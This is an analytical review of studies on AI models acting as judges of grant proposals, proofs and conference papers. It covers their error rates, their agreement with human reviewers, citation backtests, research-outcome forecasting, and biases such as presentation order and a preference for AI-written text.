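Suppose a contest receives 20 solutions, of which 2 are correct, and uses a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. On average, the judge passes 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 correct solutions and 18 × 0.20 = 3.6 wrong ones, so 35% of the 5.5 solutions it passes are correct. If 10 of the 20 solutions were correct, the same judge would pass 11.5 on average, and 83% of them would be correct.

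With p as the share of good candidates in the pool, the general formula is

share of passed candidates that are good = sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

When good candidates are rare, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. In the example with 2 correct solutions, perfect sensitivity would raise the 35% only to 36%, while a specificity of 0.95 would raise it to 68%.

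Many judges have been weakest on specificity. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, AICET, an education technology centre at the National University of Singapore, had 14 models judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Overall, the models recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest specificity, 53.5%, but the lowest sensitivity, 83.8%.

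Most of the feedback was valid, so these judges looked accurate overall. A majority vote among the 14 judges helped little. Rejecting a piece of feedback whenever at least four judges objected worked much better. This cut the largest error in estimates of how often a model's feedback was valid to 2.8%, from 14.8% with a majority vote.

The choice of voting rule also had a large effect on the grading of mathematical proofs. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave three cheap open models a correct solution to each olympiad problem and had them grade 1,000 proofs. When two of the three votes were enough to pass a proof, the models passed 91% of the proofs that experts had accepted (sensitivity) and rejected about 84% of those that experts had rejected (specificity). Requiring all three votes lowered sensitivity to 78% and raised specificity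 to about 93%.

The next table applies these measured rates to the contest with 2 correct solutions out of 20. It assumes the rates would hold in a different task, which they probably wouldn't, but it gives an idea of the range.

| Judge | Solutions passed | Share of those that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Typical judge of program feedback | 15.4 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro on program feedback | 10.0 | 17% |
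| Proof graders, two of three votes | 4.7 | 38% |
| Proof graders, all three votes | 2.8 | 56% |

Screening with the first judge would essentially not raise the share of correct entries above the original 10%. The strictest rule gives the best shortlist, but it would reject a correct solution more than a fifth of the time.

Other judges err by being too harsh. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), which compares AI judges with legal experts, the Claude and Gemini judges wrongly rejected more than three items for each one they wrongly accepted. GPT-5.4 was nearly balanced, with 1.3 wrong rejections for each wrong acceptance. An organisation can't assume that its judge is lenient or harsh, so it has to measure how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects its own kind of proposal.

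Lee, Zeng and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to use such measurements. First, people label a sample of candidates, which gives estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The true share of good candidates in the pool is then

(share passed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the contest, the judge passed 5.5 of 20 solutions, or 27.5%. The formula gives (0.275 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.10, which is the true share of correct solutions. An organiser would learn that about 2 of the 5.5 solutions are good, but somebody would still have to find out which.

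### Planted defects in real proposals

The test closest to grant review comes from Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*. They obtained six real computer science applications to EPSRC, the British public funder for engineering and the physical sciences. They devised 42 ways to damage an application, each meant to worsen it in one of six respects. Examples include inflating the budget, removing key staff and deleting the explanations of abbreviations.

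A small open model from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family reviewed the damaged applications in three ways. It either read the whole application at once, reviewed related sections separately, or played a panel of five characters, such as a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic, whose reviews a "chair" then combined. A defect counted as found only if the review criticised it or an obvious consequence of it. Three other AI models decided this by majority vote, after a check against 50 human verdicts.

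Overall, the reviews found 21.2% of the defects. The table shows the rates by type, calculated from the study's counts with half credit for partial finds.

| What the researchers damaged | Whole application | Section by section | Panel of characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the funding call | 36% | 53% | 32% |
| Budget | 27% | 39% | 31% |
| Timeline | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| Impact | 5% | 32% | 4% |
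| Team's competence | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Clarity | 1% | 15% | 3% |

Reviewing section by section was the best method for every type of defect. The panel needed far more computation than a single reading of the whole application and did no better overall. Section reviews were also more repeatable. About half of the variation in their scores reflected real differences between versions of the applications. For the other two methods, at least 86% of the variation was noise between runs.

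The rate for fit with the call may be high because the researchers created these defects by changing the funder's call document, not the application. The model may have seen many call documents in training, so an odd requirement in one could stand out.

The rate for clarity may be low because a language model is good at guessing what an unexplained abbreviation means, and so doesn't complain where a human reviewer would. The model never objected to the altered abbreviations. Thorne and colleagues had chosen this type of defect partly because experienced EPSRC reviewers raised such problems when they read the originals.

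The miss rate of four defects out of five may not apply to today's best models, because the confidential applications had to stay on isolated computers, which ruled out the strongest commercial models. The study also gives no detection rate for human reviewers, who might well miss a quietly inflated budget too. But some of the defects were cruder than anything an applicant would submit, and subtler ones would be harder to find. AAAI-26, a large AI conference, built its own flaw-finding benchmark for a pilot of AI reviews.

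### Who wrote the candidates

An AI wrote the candidates in most of these benchmarks, including JudgeBench, *No Free Labels*, the ranking study by Remeli and Hardt, and the olympiad proofs. In the Singapore study, students wrote the programs, but the judges assessed AI-written feedback on them. Researchers often use AI answers because they are cheap to produce in large numbers and easy to check when the questions have known solutions.

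Tests on human work are rarer. Thorne and colleagues used human-written applications with artificial defects, and the SPOT collection contains papers with real defects. A contest organiser would learn more from a collection of competing human designs for the same task, with a reliable record of which ones worked.

These results may not carry over well to human proposals. An AI's wrong answer to an exam question usually contains a faulty step that a judge can find in the text, but a proposal can fail because of something it omits, such as an earlier experiment that ruled out the method. JudgeBench also keeps style constant within each pair, while human applicants differ greatly in how well they write, so any preference for polished prose could affect the result more.

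The inputs in the EPSRC study were also far longer than a typical exam answer, often exceeding 30,000 tokens (word fragments). Subramanian found that even the best decision models fell 10 to 12 points behind GPT-5.6 on long inputs, although they had matched it without reasoning on short pairs. A 95% score on JudgeBench is therefore good evidence that a model can spot a flawed derivation, but weak evidence of how well it would judge a forty-page proposal.

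### When no judge is needed for correctness

Sometimes an organisation can check a proposal without relying on an AI judge. It can run a submitted program against a set of tests, or use a proof assistant such as Lean, which mechanically checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. Grayzel contrasts such guarantees with AI grades, which can't certify that a proof is correct. Even when all three models in that study had to agree, experts had failed about one in seven of the proofs the models passed.

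People still have some checking to do. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody has to check that the statement means what the applicant claims.

If six programs pass all the tests, the organisation still has to decide which one it wants, and AI judges often disagree on such questions. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 separate qualities. For one pair of answers about home workouts, 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which was better. All 19 rated the second answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight rated the first more insightful. The judges mostly agreed on how the answers differed but gave those differences different weights.

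Cao and colleagues then kept each model's verdicts on the separate qualities and learned new weights for them from examples of the desired choices. Average agreement with the desired choices on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. A contest organiser could do something similar by hand, asking the AI to compare the working programs separately on speed, running cost and ease of maintenance, and then deciding how much each should count.

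## Do its rankings match expert reviewers and later results?

Most proposals in a funding call have no known correct score, so researchers compare an AI's ranking with experts' scores or with what the projects later produced. On recent British grant applications, an AI agreed with a human reviewer slightly less than two human reviewers agreed with each other. Among conference papers, those picked by another AI later received about as many citations as those picked by the organisers. Each result is weak evidence by itself, because reviewers agree so little with each other and citations depend on popularity as well as quality.

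### British grant applications

Thelwall and colleagues studied 2,267 applications from four open calls in 2023, two run by EPSRC and two by ESRC, its counterpart for the social sciences. Gemma 3 27B, the best of six models with freely downloadable weights, averaged a rank correlation of 0.26 with the mean reviewer score across the four calls. The two models that reason before answering did worse.

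Two groups of experts had already scored these applications. Outside reviewers each scored an application on request. Members of the funding panel then read the reviews and gave their own preliminary scores to the applications still under consideration. The table shows how well individual experts agreed with each other and with the AI. The last column converts each correlation into the share of one judge's top fifth that would also be in the other's, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

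| Comparison | Rank correlation | Shared part of the top fifth |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer and another | 0.24 | 31% |
| AI and one reviewer | 0.19 | 28% |
| One panellist and another | 0.38 | 38% |
| AI and one panellist | 0.14 | 26% |
| Two random orders | 0 | 20% |

It is tempting to compare the AI's 0.26 with the reviewers' 0.24 and conclude that the AI beat them. But the 0.26 is a correlation with an average of several reviewers, and an average is less noisy than a single score. If single reviewers correlate with each other at r, a new reviewer should correlate with the average of k others at about

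r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.24 and three reviewers, this gives 0.34, which is the fair figure to set against the AI's 0.26.

The gap between AI and human agreement was much larger for panellists than for reviewers. In one ESRC call, the AI's scores correlated with individual panellists' scores at only 0.08, while panellists' scores correlated with each other at 0.23. Some of this gap may be because the panellists had all read the same reviews, which the AI had not seen. Thelwall and colleagues also suggest that panel members interpret the scale more consistently than occasional reviewers do.

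The AI also had only the sections on vision and approach to work from, although its instructions asked about the team, the costs and the ethics too. Confidentiality ruled out the strongest commercial models, as it did in the test with planted defects. The figures therefore probably understate what a current model could do with a complete application, but the study doesn't show by how much.

### What an AI score would add

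Low agreement among reviewers is normal. Thelwall and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.2 in an earlier analysis of 4,000 social science proposals, and *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* gives a usual range of 0.2 to 0.4 for major funding agencies. Since a single reviewer is a poor guide to what other reviewers would think, AI scores that show only mediocre agreement with reviewers are more useful than they seem.

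Suppose that the right answer is the average view of an unlimited number of reviewers, and that each reviewer's score is this consensus plus independent noise. Two reviewers who correlate at 0.24 would then each correlate with the consensus at √0.24, or 0.49. The AI correlates with a single reviewer at 0.19, so its correlation with the consensus would be 0.19/0.49, or about 0.38. These correlations can be used to calculate how closely various combinations of scores, optimally weighted, would follow the consensus.

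| Who scores the proposal | Correlation with the consensus |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.38 |
| One reviewer | 0.49 |
| Two reviewers | 0.62 |
| Two reviewers and the AI | 0.67 |
| Three reviewers | 0.70 |
| Three reviewers and the AI | 0.73 |
| Four reviewers | 0.75 |

On these assumptions, replacing one of three reviewers with the AI would reduce accuracy only slightly, and adding the AI as a fourth judge would help a bit more than half as much as adding a fourth person. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that AI could replace one reviewer, but they think the correlations are too weak for it to replace experts at the final panel stage. The wider University of Sheffield project, *Can Large Language Models support research grant peer review?*, also includes plans to simulate review with AI scores included and to study the effects on equality and diversity.

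The calculation generously assumes that the AI's errors are unrelated to the reviewers' errors and that the consensus is correct. If most reviewers undervalue the same kind of applicant, adding reviewers will only reproduce the consensus more faithfully, and an AI that has picked up the same prejudice will get credit for it.

### Swedish fellowships and a Stanford backtest

The Swedish proposals in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* illustrate that danger. They were 142 applications for medical research fellowships from 1994. Wennerås and Wold studied the same competition in 1997 and found that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get comparable scores. An AI that matched those reviewers perfectly would have reproduced that disparity. Sandström and Thelwall removed personal information before the models read the proposals.

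The best model, again Gemma 3 27B, reached a correlation of 0.33 with the expert scores, and the average across models was 0.22. Two expert panels had scored 26 of the applications, and their scores correlated at 0.62. With so few cases, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.3 and 0.8. Panel scores should also agree better than single reviewers' scores, so this is a stricter comparison than the British one.

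Gemma's correlation was 0.33 when it saw only titles and summaries, and 0.24 when it had the full text. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the scores are guesses based on patterns, because a model can't assess a method it hasn't read. It may only be recognising topics and approaches that reviewers tend to like. Such guesses can still help to sort many applications, but they are a poor reason to give an applicant for a rejection.

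Stanford Impact Labs compared its AI's rankings of more than 200 past applications with its own funding decisions. The AI was as good as the generalist reviewers at spotting the proposals that were eventually funded, but it would have shortlisted somewhat different projects.

This test favoured the humans because a proposal normally had to pass the generalists' screening before it could win money. It may also have favoured the AI, since funders announce their winners and a model could have come across some of the funded projects in its training data or while searching the literature. The generalists were also easier to beat than subject experts, because they often worked outside their own fields.

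### Requests for neutron beam time

Ding and colleagues reported much higher agreement at Oak Ridge. They had the AI rank the proposals for three instruments separately in each of 20 half-yearly rounds. The correlation between the AI's rankings and the human ones ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 and was typically around 0.6. The task was easier in some ways than judging British grants, since the proposals were short and competing proposals all asked for time on the same instrument. Part of the wide range is probably due to chance, because with 30 to 50 proposals per round, a correlation can easily move by 0.15 or more from luck alone.

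The handling of ties also pushed the figures up. When two proposals had the same AI score, the researchers ordered them by their human scores, and when two had the same human score, they ordered them by their AI scores. If five proposals tied in the human scores, their "human" ranking was the AI's ranking, so the two rankings of those five were bound to match. This may have happened often, because averages of at most three human scores can easily coincide.

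The researchers also report that the correlation rose to at least 0.5 in every round after they removed the 10% of proposals on which the two rankings differed most. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because removing the largest disagreements raises the correlation between almost any two rankings. But it shows that a small number of proposals caused much of the disagreement, and a review committee could reread those.

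Ding and colleagues also compared both rankings with later publications. They gave each accepted proposal a rank R from 0 (top) to 1 (bottom) and calculated

M = sum of (1 − R) × publications / sum of publications

If a publication drew on several proposals, each got an equal share of the credit. M is high when the proposals that led to publications are near the top of the ranking. Suppose 20 proposals were accepted and five of them led to one paper each. A perfect ranking would put those five first and score about 0.89, and the worst possible ranking would score about 0.11.

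A random order would score 0.5 on average, because each proposal's R would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its 1 − R would average 0.5 however many papers it produced. On the EQ-SANS instrument, the AI ranking scored 0.481 and the human ranking 0.474. On another instrument, POWGEN, the AI ranking scored 0.542 and the human ranking 0.514.

Ding and colleagues correctly conclude that the AI is no worse than human reviewers at finding proposals with publication potential. But on EQ-SANS, neither ranking beat a random order. Both scored slightly below 0.5, a difference about as large as chance would produce, given that scores varied a lot between rounds and there were at most 20 rounds. POWGEN's figures are a little better but still not clearly above 0.5. Matching human reviewers therefore doesn't show that the AI can pick productive projects, because the reviewers did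 not clearly beat chance either.

The test could have shown little more because, like UKRI's records, it covers only accepted proposals. The experts had already removed the proposals they liked least, and differences among the remaining ones may have been small. Both rankings might be good at telling strong proposals from hopeless ones and still look random in this test.

### Citations to conference papers

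Researchers can still read and cite papers that a conference rejects, so Zhang and colleagues could use citations to test their ranking of 7,158 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. Their judge was GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model. They let the AI "accept" as many papers as the conference had accepted, then counted the citations that each set later received.

| How the papers were chosen | Average citations per paper |
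|---|---|
| AI, comparing papers in pairs | 20.0 |
| ICLR's human reviewers | 19.4 |
| AI in pairs, with the humans' mix of research areas | 19.0 |
| AI, scoring papers one at a time | 11.4 |
| At random | 8.6 |

The same model improved on random selection about four times as much when it compared papers as when it scored them. A funder that gets useless results from one method therefore can't conclude that the model would also fail with another.

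The AI and the conference chose quite different papers, but the averages for their selections were nearly equal. Of the 2,235 papers that ICLR accepted, the AI accepted 918, or 41%. Two unrelated selections of this size would share about 31%, because ICLR accepted 31% of the papers. The AI's agreement with ICLR was therefore about 14% of the way from chance to full agreement.

Zhang and colleagues describe this overlap as roughly on par with human consistency, since the second committee in the NeurIPS 2021 experiment accepted 48% of the papers the first had accepted. But NeurIPS accepted only about a quarter of submissions that year, so chance agreement was lower than at ICLR. The two NeurIPS committees' agreement was about 30% of the way from chance to full agreement, roughly twice as far as the AI's at ICLR.

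The AI was more likely to accept papers that ICLR's reviewers liked more. It accepted 52% of the papers chosen for talks, 47% of the "spotlight" papers, 39% of the ordinary acceptances and 27% of the rejections. But it would still have turned down 41 of the 86 papers chosen for talks.

ICLR had rejected the other 1,317 papers on the AI's list. Since the 918 shared papers count equally in both averages, these rejected papers must have received about one citation more on average than the 1,317 papers that only the humans accepted. They did so without the attention and citations that acceptance itself brings. But citation averages depend heavily on a few famous papers, and a single paper with about 1,400 citations would account for the whole difference. The AI therefore roughly equalled the humans by this measure.

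### Which papers the AI preferred

The AI's choices would have changed the mix of research at the conference. The AI accepted 56% of robotics papers, compared with the humans' 32%, and 51% of papers on societal questions, compared with 30%. It accepted 12% of papers in learning theory, the mathematical study of what machines can learn, compared with the humans' 50%, and 12% of optimisation papers, compared with 31%.

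Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have favored applications because its training text contains a lot of practical material, or because it was too weak at mathematics to follow the theory. Stronger models should be fairer to theorists if the cause was weak mathematics, but they might not be if it was the training text.

The AI also preferred familiar topics. For each paper, the researchers used a model that turns texts into points in space to measure how far its abstract was from the most similar abstract at the same conference. At every conference tested, this distance was smaller for the AI's top picks than for the humans'. This is a crude measure of novelty, since an abstract can resemble many others and still contain an original idea, but the result is hard to dismiss because it was so consistent.

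Well-known institutions also did better in the AI's rankings than in the humans'. Ten institutions accounted for 37% of the AI's top-tier papers at ICLR 2024, compared with 27% of the humans'. The figures for ICLR 2023 were 44% and 27%. The prompt had no field for authors' names, so the model was probably responding to features common in papers from rich laboratories, such as expensive experiments or polished writing.

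These preferences make the citation result harder to interpret. Papers on popular topics from famous laboratories tend to attract citations whatever their quality, so an AI that favours them will do well on a citation test. When the AI had to accept the same mix of research areas as the humans, its average fell only from 20.0 to 19.0, so research area alone explains little of its success. The analysis made no similar adjustment for institutions or novelty.

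### Training a judge to predict citations

Other researchers have trained models on citation counts. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a judge trained on pairs of papers in which one had received significantly more citations than the other. Both papers in a pair came from the same field and year, which keeps the judge from simply learning that older papers and papers in larger fields get more citations, but doesn't remove the advantage of having a famous author.

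The ratings in *ReviewGuard* (2026) followed later citations more closely than human reviewers' ratings did, and the differences were largest among highly cited papers. But human reviewers aren't trying to predict citations, so a model trained to predict them has an obvious advantage on this test. *ReviewGuard* warns against using predicted citations as a selection criterion and cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Applicants who knew that a funder selected for predicted citations would move towards crowded topics.

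*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) argues from earlier research that citation measures reflect visibility, prestige and networks more than quality. One alternative to citations is to train on which venue accepted a work, as in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026). This avoids both the years of waiting for citations and the boost that a prestigious venue gives them. But it brings back the earlier problem, because a model trained on past acceptances learns what past reviewers liked.

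### Predicting which idea will work

A stricter test is whether an AI can predict the result of an experiment. Wen, Si and colleagues (*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, 2025) gave models two ideas for solving the same problem in AI research, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety rules. The model had to pick the one that had worked better on a set of standard tests. The pairs came from published papers, and at least one idea in each test pair had appeared after the main model's training data ended.

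The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It then got 77% of 1,585 new pairs right, compared with about 52% before the training. As on JudgeBench, a pair counted as wrong if the model chose differently when the order was reversed.

Twenty-five experts in language technology also judged 45 of the pairs, with five experts on each. The majority view was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), about the same as chance, while the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). Even the best expert on each topic, picked with hindsight, reached only 60%. The sample is too small to show how large the AI's lead is, but the results are fairly strong evidence that experts find this kind of prediction very hard.

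Published ideas are an easier test than grant proposals, because their descriptions come from papers written after the experiments. The researchers removed the results, but an author who knows what worked will still describe the final method, with its early problems fixed. The most relevant figure for a funder is the system's 63.6% accuracy on 35 unpublished ideas that other researchers had carried out, though this is a small sample.

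Wen and colleagues describe untrained models as no better than random guessing. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) puts the chance level under this rule at 25%, which holds for a model that guesses afresh each time. A model that guesses once and sticks to its choice would score 50%. GPT-4.1 scored 52%, so it may have some real ability that its inconsistent answers obscure.

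In their own test of 869 pairs, Mule and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 61.1% without special training. A model small enough to run on a single graphics card scored 77.1% after training on past results. The small model was correct on about 85% of pairs with clear differences and 71% of close ones, which is where a funding cutoff usually falls.

The trained model lost its advantage over GPT-5 outside the field it was trained on. On pairs from areas such as speech synthesis and the properties of molecules, it scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Both beat a model that guesses at random each time it sees a pair, but not one that makes an arbitrary choice and sticks to it. A funder that trains a judge on its past projects in one field will probably have to train it again for another.

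The evidence from the rest of science is mixed. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turned 4,760 advances from eight disciplines into forecasting questions. GPT-5.4 was right only 49% of the time about whether a described advance would happen by a given date, and none of the six models tested exceeded 53%. Answering "no" every time would have scored 57%. But when GPT-5.4 had to choose which of four approaches would solve a stated problem, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

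One question was about painkillers that act on the same receptor as morphine. GPT-5.4 rated it unlikely that researchers would find a compound that strengthens pain relief without also affecting breathing, because the finding was so specific. Researchers did find one, and the model also picked the wrong mechanism in the multiple-choice version of the question.

The 79% is the more encouraging number because choosing between competing approaches is closer to what a funding panel does than predicting whether a result will appear by a given month. But three of the four options in each question were invented. In a real funding call, every option comes from a team that believes in it, and several may work.

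### Compared with a lottery

Some funders use partial lotteries, in which reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that AI could replace these lotteries. They argue that an AI whose scores tend to agree with the experts' would on average choose better proposals than a random draw.

If scores follow a bell curve, a ranking achieves a share of the possible gain over a lottery about equal to its correlation with the standard. Funding the top fifth of applications by the reviewers' average score would raise the mean score of funded applications 1.4 standard deviations above a lottery's. An AI with a correlation of 0.26 would raise it by about 0.37 standard deviations, roughly a quarter as much. For any two British applications, Gemma's scores would pick the one with the higher average reviewer score 57% to 61%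 of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

A partial lottery chooses among the proposals left after the weak ones are rejected, which are harder to tell apart. Among the shortlisted British applications, the AI's scores had a correlation of only 0.17 with the average panellist score, so selecting by them would achieve about a sixth of the possible gain. The AI did much better on the ICLR papers when judged by citations, but it showed no clear gain on the accepted Oak Ridge proposals. Funders would have to test the AI on proposals that had already passed their own first stage.

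A lottery also favours no paper over another, a merit that an average doesn't measure. At ICLR 2024, a random draw would have accepted 31% of the learning theory papers, while the AI accepted 12%. A theory paper entered in three such draws would have a 67% chance of being accepted at least once, but an AI that marks a paper down for its subject will probably do so all three times.

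## What does an AI judge favour besides merit?

At ICLR 2024, the AI's ranking favoured applied research, familiar topics and well-known institutions. Factors unrelated to the research can also affect an AI's judgement, such as which proposal it reads first, a proposal's length and whether an AI wrote it. Organisations can largely correct for order, and length has little effect on recent models. The preference for AI-written text is harder to correct. In one experiment, AI reviewers scored AI-written research plans almost a point higher out of five than human-written ones, while human reviewers scored the two about equally.

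### Which proposal comes first

Order matters most when two candidates are close in quality, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). One would expect this if coming first (or last) gives a proposal a small, constant advantage, since a small advantage can overturn only a narrow preference. The Bradley-Terry model can include such an effect, as *DIAL* (2026) notes. One way is to multiply the strength of whichever proposal comes first by a factor γ:

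P(i beats j when i comes first) = γ × s_i / (γ × s_i + s_j)

If γ is 1.5, the first of two equally strong proposals wins 60% of the time. A proposal ten times as strong as its rival wins 94% of the time when it comes first and 87% when it comes second, so the order rarely changes the result.

An organisation that randomises the order in which the judge sees each pair of proposals can estimate the order effect, γ, together with the proposals' strengths. It then needs only one comparison per pair, half as many as running both orders. But this correction assumes that γ is the same for every pair, so running both orders is safer.

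The effect of presentation order varies with the material, so an organisation needs to measure it on its own kind of proposal. Norman and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only about four percentage points on chatbot answers. When the same model compared text summaries for *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdict depended on the order in 908 cases. In 794 of them it picked whichever text came second both times, and in only one did it pick whichever came first both times. Laurito, Davis and colleagues found in *AI–AI bias* (2025) that GPT-4 picked the first of two paper abstracts 47% of the time but the first of two film summaries 73% of the time.

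Judging each pair in both orders stops a judge from favouring either position overall, but it doesn't make the judge better at identifying the stronger proposal. Suppose a judge picks the first proposal regardless of merit in 80% of comparisons, and picks the better one 90% of the time in the rest. If it sees every pair in both orders, it is right in 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of comparisons. Some small models may be about this bad. In a test on 1,120 pairs of answers, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that Llama 3 8B's verdict failed to reverse in 76% of pairs when the answers were swapped, compared with 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

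Stronger judges seem to be more consistent on difficult material. Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict on 8% of ordinary chatbot pairs and 25% of the harder JudgeBench pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed theirs less often on the harder pairs.

### Length, polish and tone

A longer text usually makes more points, so a judge can mistake length for thoroughness. Studies from around 2023 found a large bias toward longer text, but it has mostly disappeared in newer tests. Norman and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.01 or less between a judge's verdict and the difference in length between two answers, for all 21 models they tested. Padding a proposal therefore probably helps an applicant little. A funder should still check for this bias, because the study used only one set of instructions and only chatbot answers.

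Polished writing has a clearer effect. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) had an AI rephrase human-written papers one paragraph at a time while keeping the content the same. The average score from an AI reviewer rose from 5.69 to 5.94 out of 10 once the AI had rephrased 40% of the text. The system accepted papers at a score of 6, so even this small gain could get a borderline paper accepted. Some of the gain may be deserved, since clearer writing is a real improvement.

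An AI judge may also penalise a negative tone. Among the human-written papers, those with more negative words in the abstract, such as words about risks or biases, got lower scores from the AI reviewer. Li and colleagues interpret this as an aversion to critical statements. The papers also differed in topic and quality, so the evidence is only suggestive. If the interpretation is right, an applicant who describes a project's risks frankly could lose points for it.

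A funder can use a page limit and a fixed template to remove differences in length and layout, but not in phrasing, which is probably part of what distinguishes AI-written proposals from human ones.

### Proposals written by AI

In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues tested this preference on short research proposals. Several of them work at Kavli IPMU, a research institute at the University of Tokyo. For each of eight projects, an expert supplied a title, a background paragraph and a goal. A graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic wrote a one-page plan, and ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote one from the same material.

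The 8 human and 24 AI proposals all followed one template, with at most five steps and under 300 words on methods. The researchers used ChatGPT to correct typos and grammar in the human proposals so that errors would not reveal who wrote them. Four human reviewers and two AI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, then scored every proposal from 1 to 5 on four criteria without being told who had written it.

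The human reviewers gave the human-written plans an average of 3.52 and the AI-written plans 3.51. Claude's averages were 3.59 for the human-written plans and 4.47 for the AI-written ones, and ChatGPT's were 3.47 and 4.41. Both AI judges therefore scored the human-written plans about the same as the human reviewers did, but scored the AI-written plans at least 0.9 points higher. The table shows how many more points the AI-written plans received than the human-written ones on each criterion, calculated from the study's averages.

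| Criterion | Human reviewers | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity and structure | +0.08 | +1.13 | +1.21 |
| Resources and tools | +0.17 | +1.21 | +1.13 |
| Suitability of methods | −0.26 | +0.58 | +0.75 |
| Feasibility, timeline and risk | −0.07 | +0.58 | +0.67 |
| Average | −0.01 | +0.88 | +0.94 |

The AI reviewers scored the average AI-written plan about 1.4 to 1.9 standard deviations above the average human-written plan. They preferred the AI-written plans in all eight projects, while the human reviewers preferred the human-written plan in five.

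The scoring guide may explain part of the difference. Under it, plans earned top marks for listing their datasets, software and computing needs precisely and addressing risks clearly. The AI-written plans tended to include exhaustive lists of tools and a standard step on risk. An AI reviewer that followed the guide literally would reward these, but the human reviewers complained of irrelevant tools and unrealistic timelines. A funder could reduce the problem somewhat by asking whether the listed resources suit the project.

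The two AI reviewers also correctly guessed whether a human or an AI had written each of the 32 proposals. The human reviewers correctly identified 79% of the AI-written proposals and 72% of the human-written ones. But the preference for AI-written proposals doesn't seem to depend on recognising the author. In a separate run, an OpenAI model scored the proposals before anyone asked it who had written them, and the gap was just as large. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, recognised only 67% of the AI-written proposals and still scored them about half a point higher than the human-written ones.

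Liu and colleagues found no sign that the models favoured their own developer's work. Both AI reviewers gave ChatGPT's plans their highest average score, and both ranked Claude's plans last among the three AI authors.

They also report that the AI plans' advantage was largest where the human plan was weakest, with a correlation of −0.95. This correlation is less informative than it seems, because the advantage is the AI plan's score minus the human plan's. If the AI plans had scored the same in every project, the correlation would have been exactly −1.

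The experiment was small, and its four human reviewers, who were among the paper's authors, often disagreed with one another. It also had no independent measure of which plans were better, so the humans could have been the ones who were wrong. But the gap appeared with every AI reviewer tested.

### Other evidence, and a counterexample

Laurito and colleagues had earlier asked models to choose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by an AI. They showed each pair in both orders and kept the AI's paper abstracts to roughly the length of the human ones. The table shows how often people and AI models chose GPT-4's description.

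| What the text described | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer products | 36% | 89% |
| Scientific papers | 61% | 78% |
| Films | 58% | 70% |

People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts to the scientists' own, so some of the models' preference may reflect better writing. The bias is how much more often the models chose GPT-4's version than people did, which was 17 percentage points for papers. Only 13 research assistants supplied the human choices, and the models are now old.

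Li and colleagues had an AI write whole papers on the same topics as 100 real ICLR submissions. The AI made up the experimental results, because running the experiments would have taken too long. An AI reviewer accepted 78% of the AI's papers and 49% of the human ones, and it preferred the fabricated research to the real research more often than not. The researchers then picked the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewer favoured the AI paper by the widest margin, which made some disagreement with human judges likely. The human judges preferred the human paper 57% of the time and the AI paper 33% of the time.

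The main evidence on the other side is *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026), which analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three machine-learning conferences and used word frequencies to estimate which texts an AI had helped to write. At ICLR, reviewers who used AI seemed to favour papers whose authors had used it, by an extra 0.38 points on a ten-point scale. When the researchers compared reviews of the same paper, the difference fell to 0.10 points, which could be chance. Among accepted papers, they found no clear effect.

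Their explanation is that AI-assisted reviewers are lenient towards weak papers in general, and AI-assisted papers are more often weak. This leniency was much stronger when GPT-4o wrote the whole review, because it gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7.

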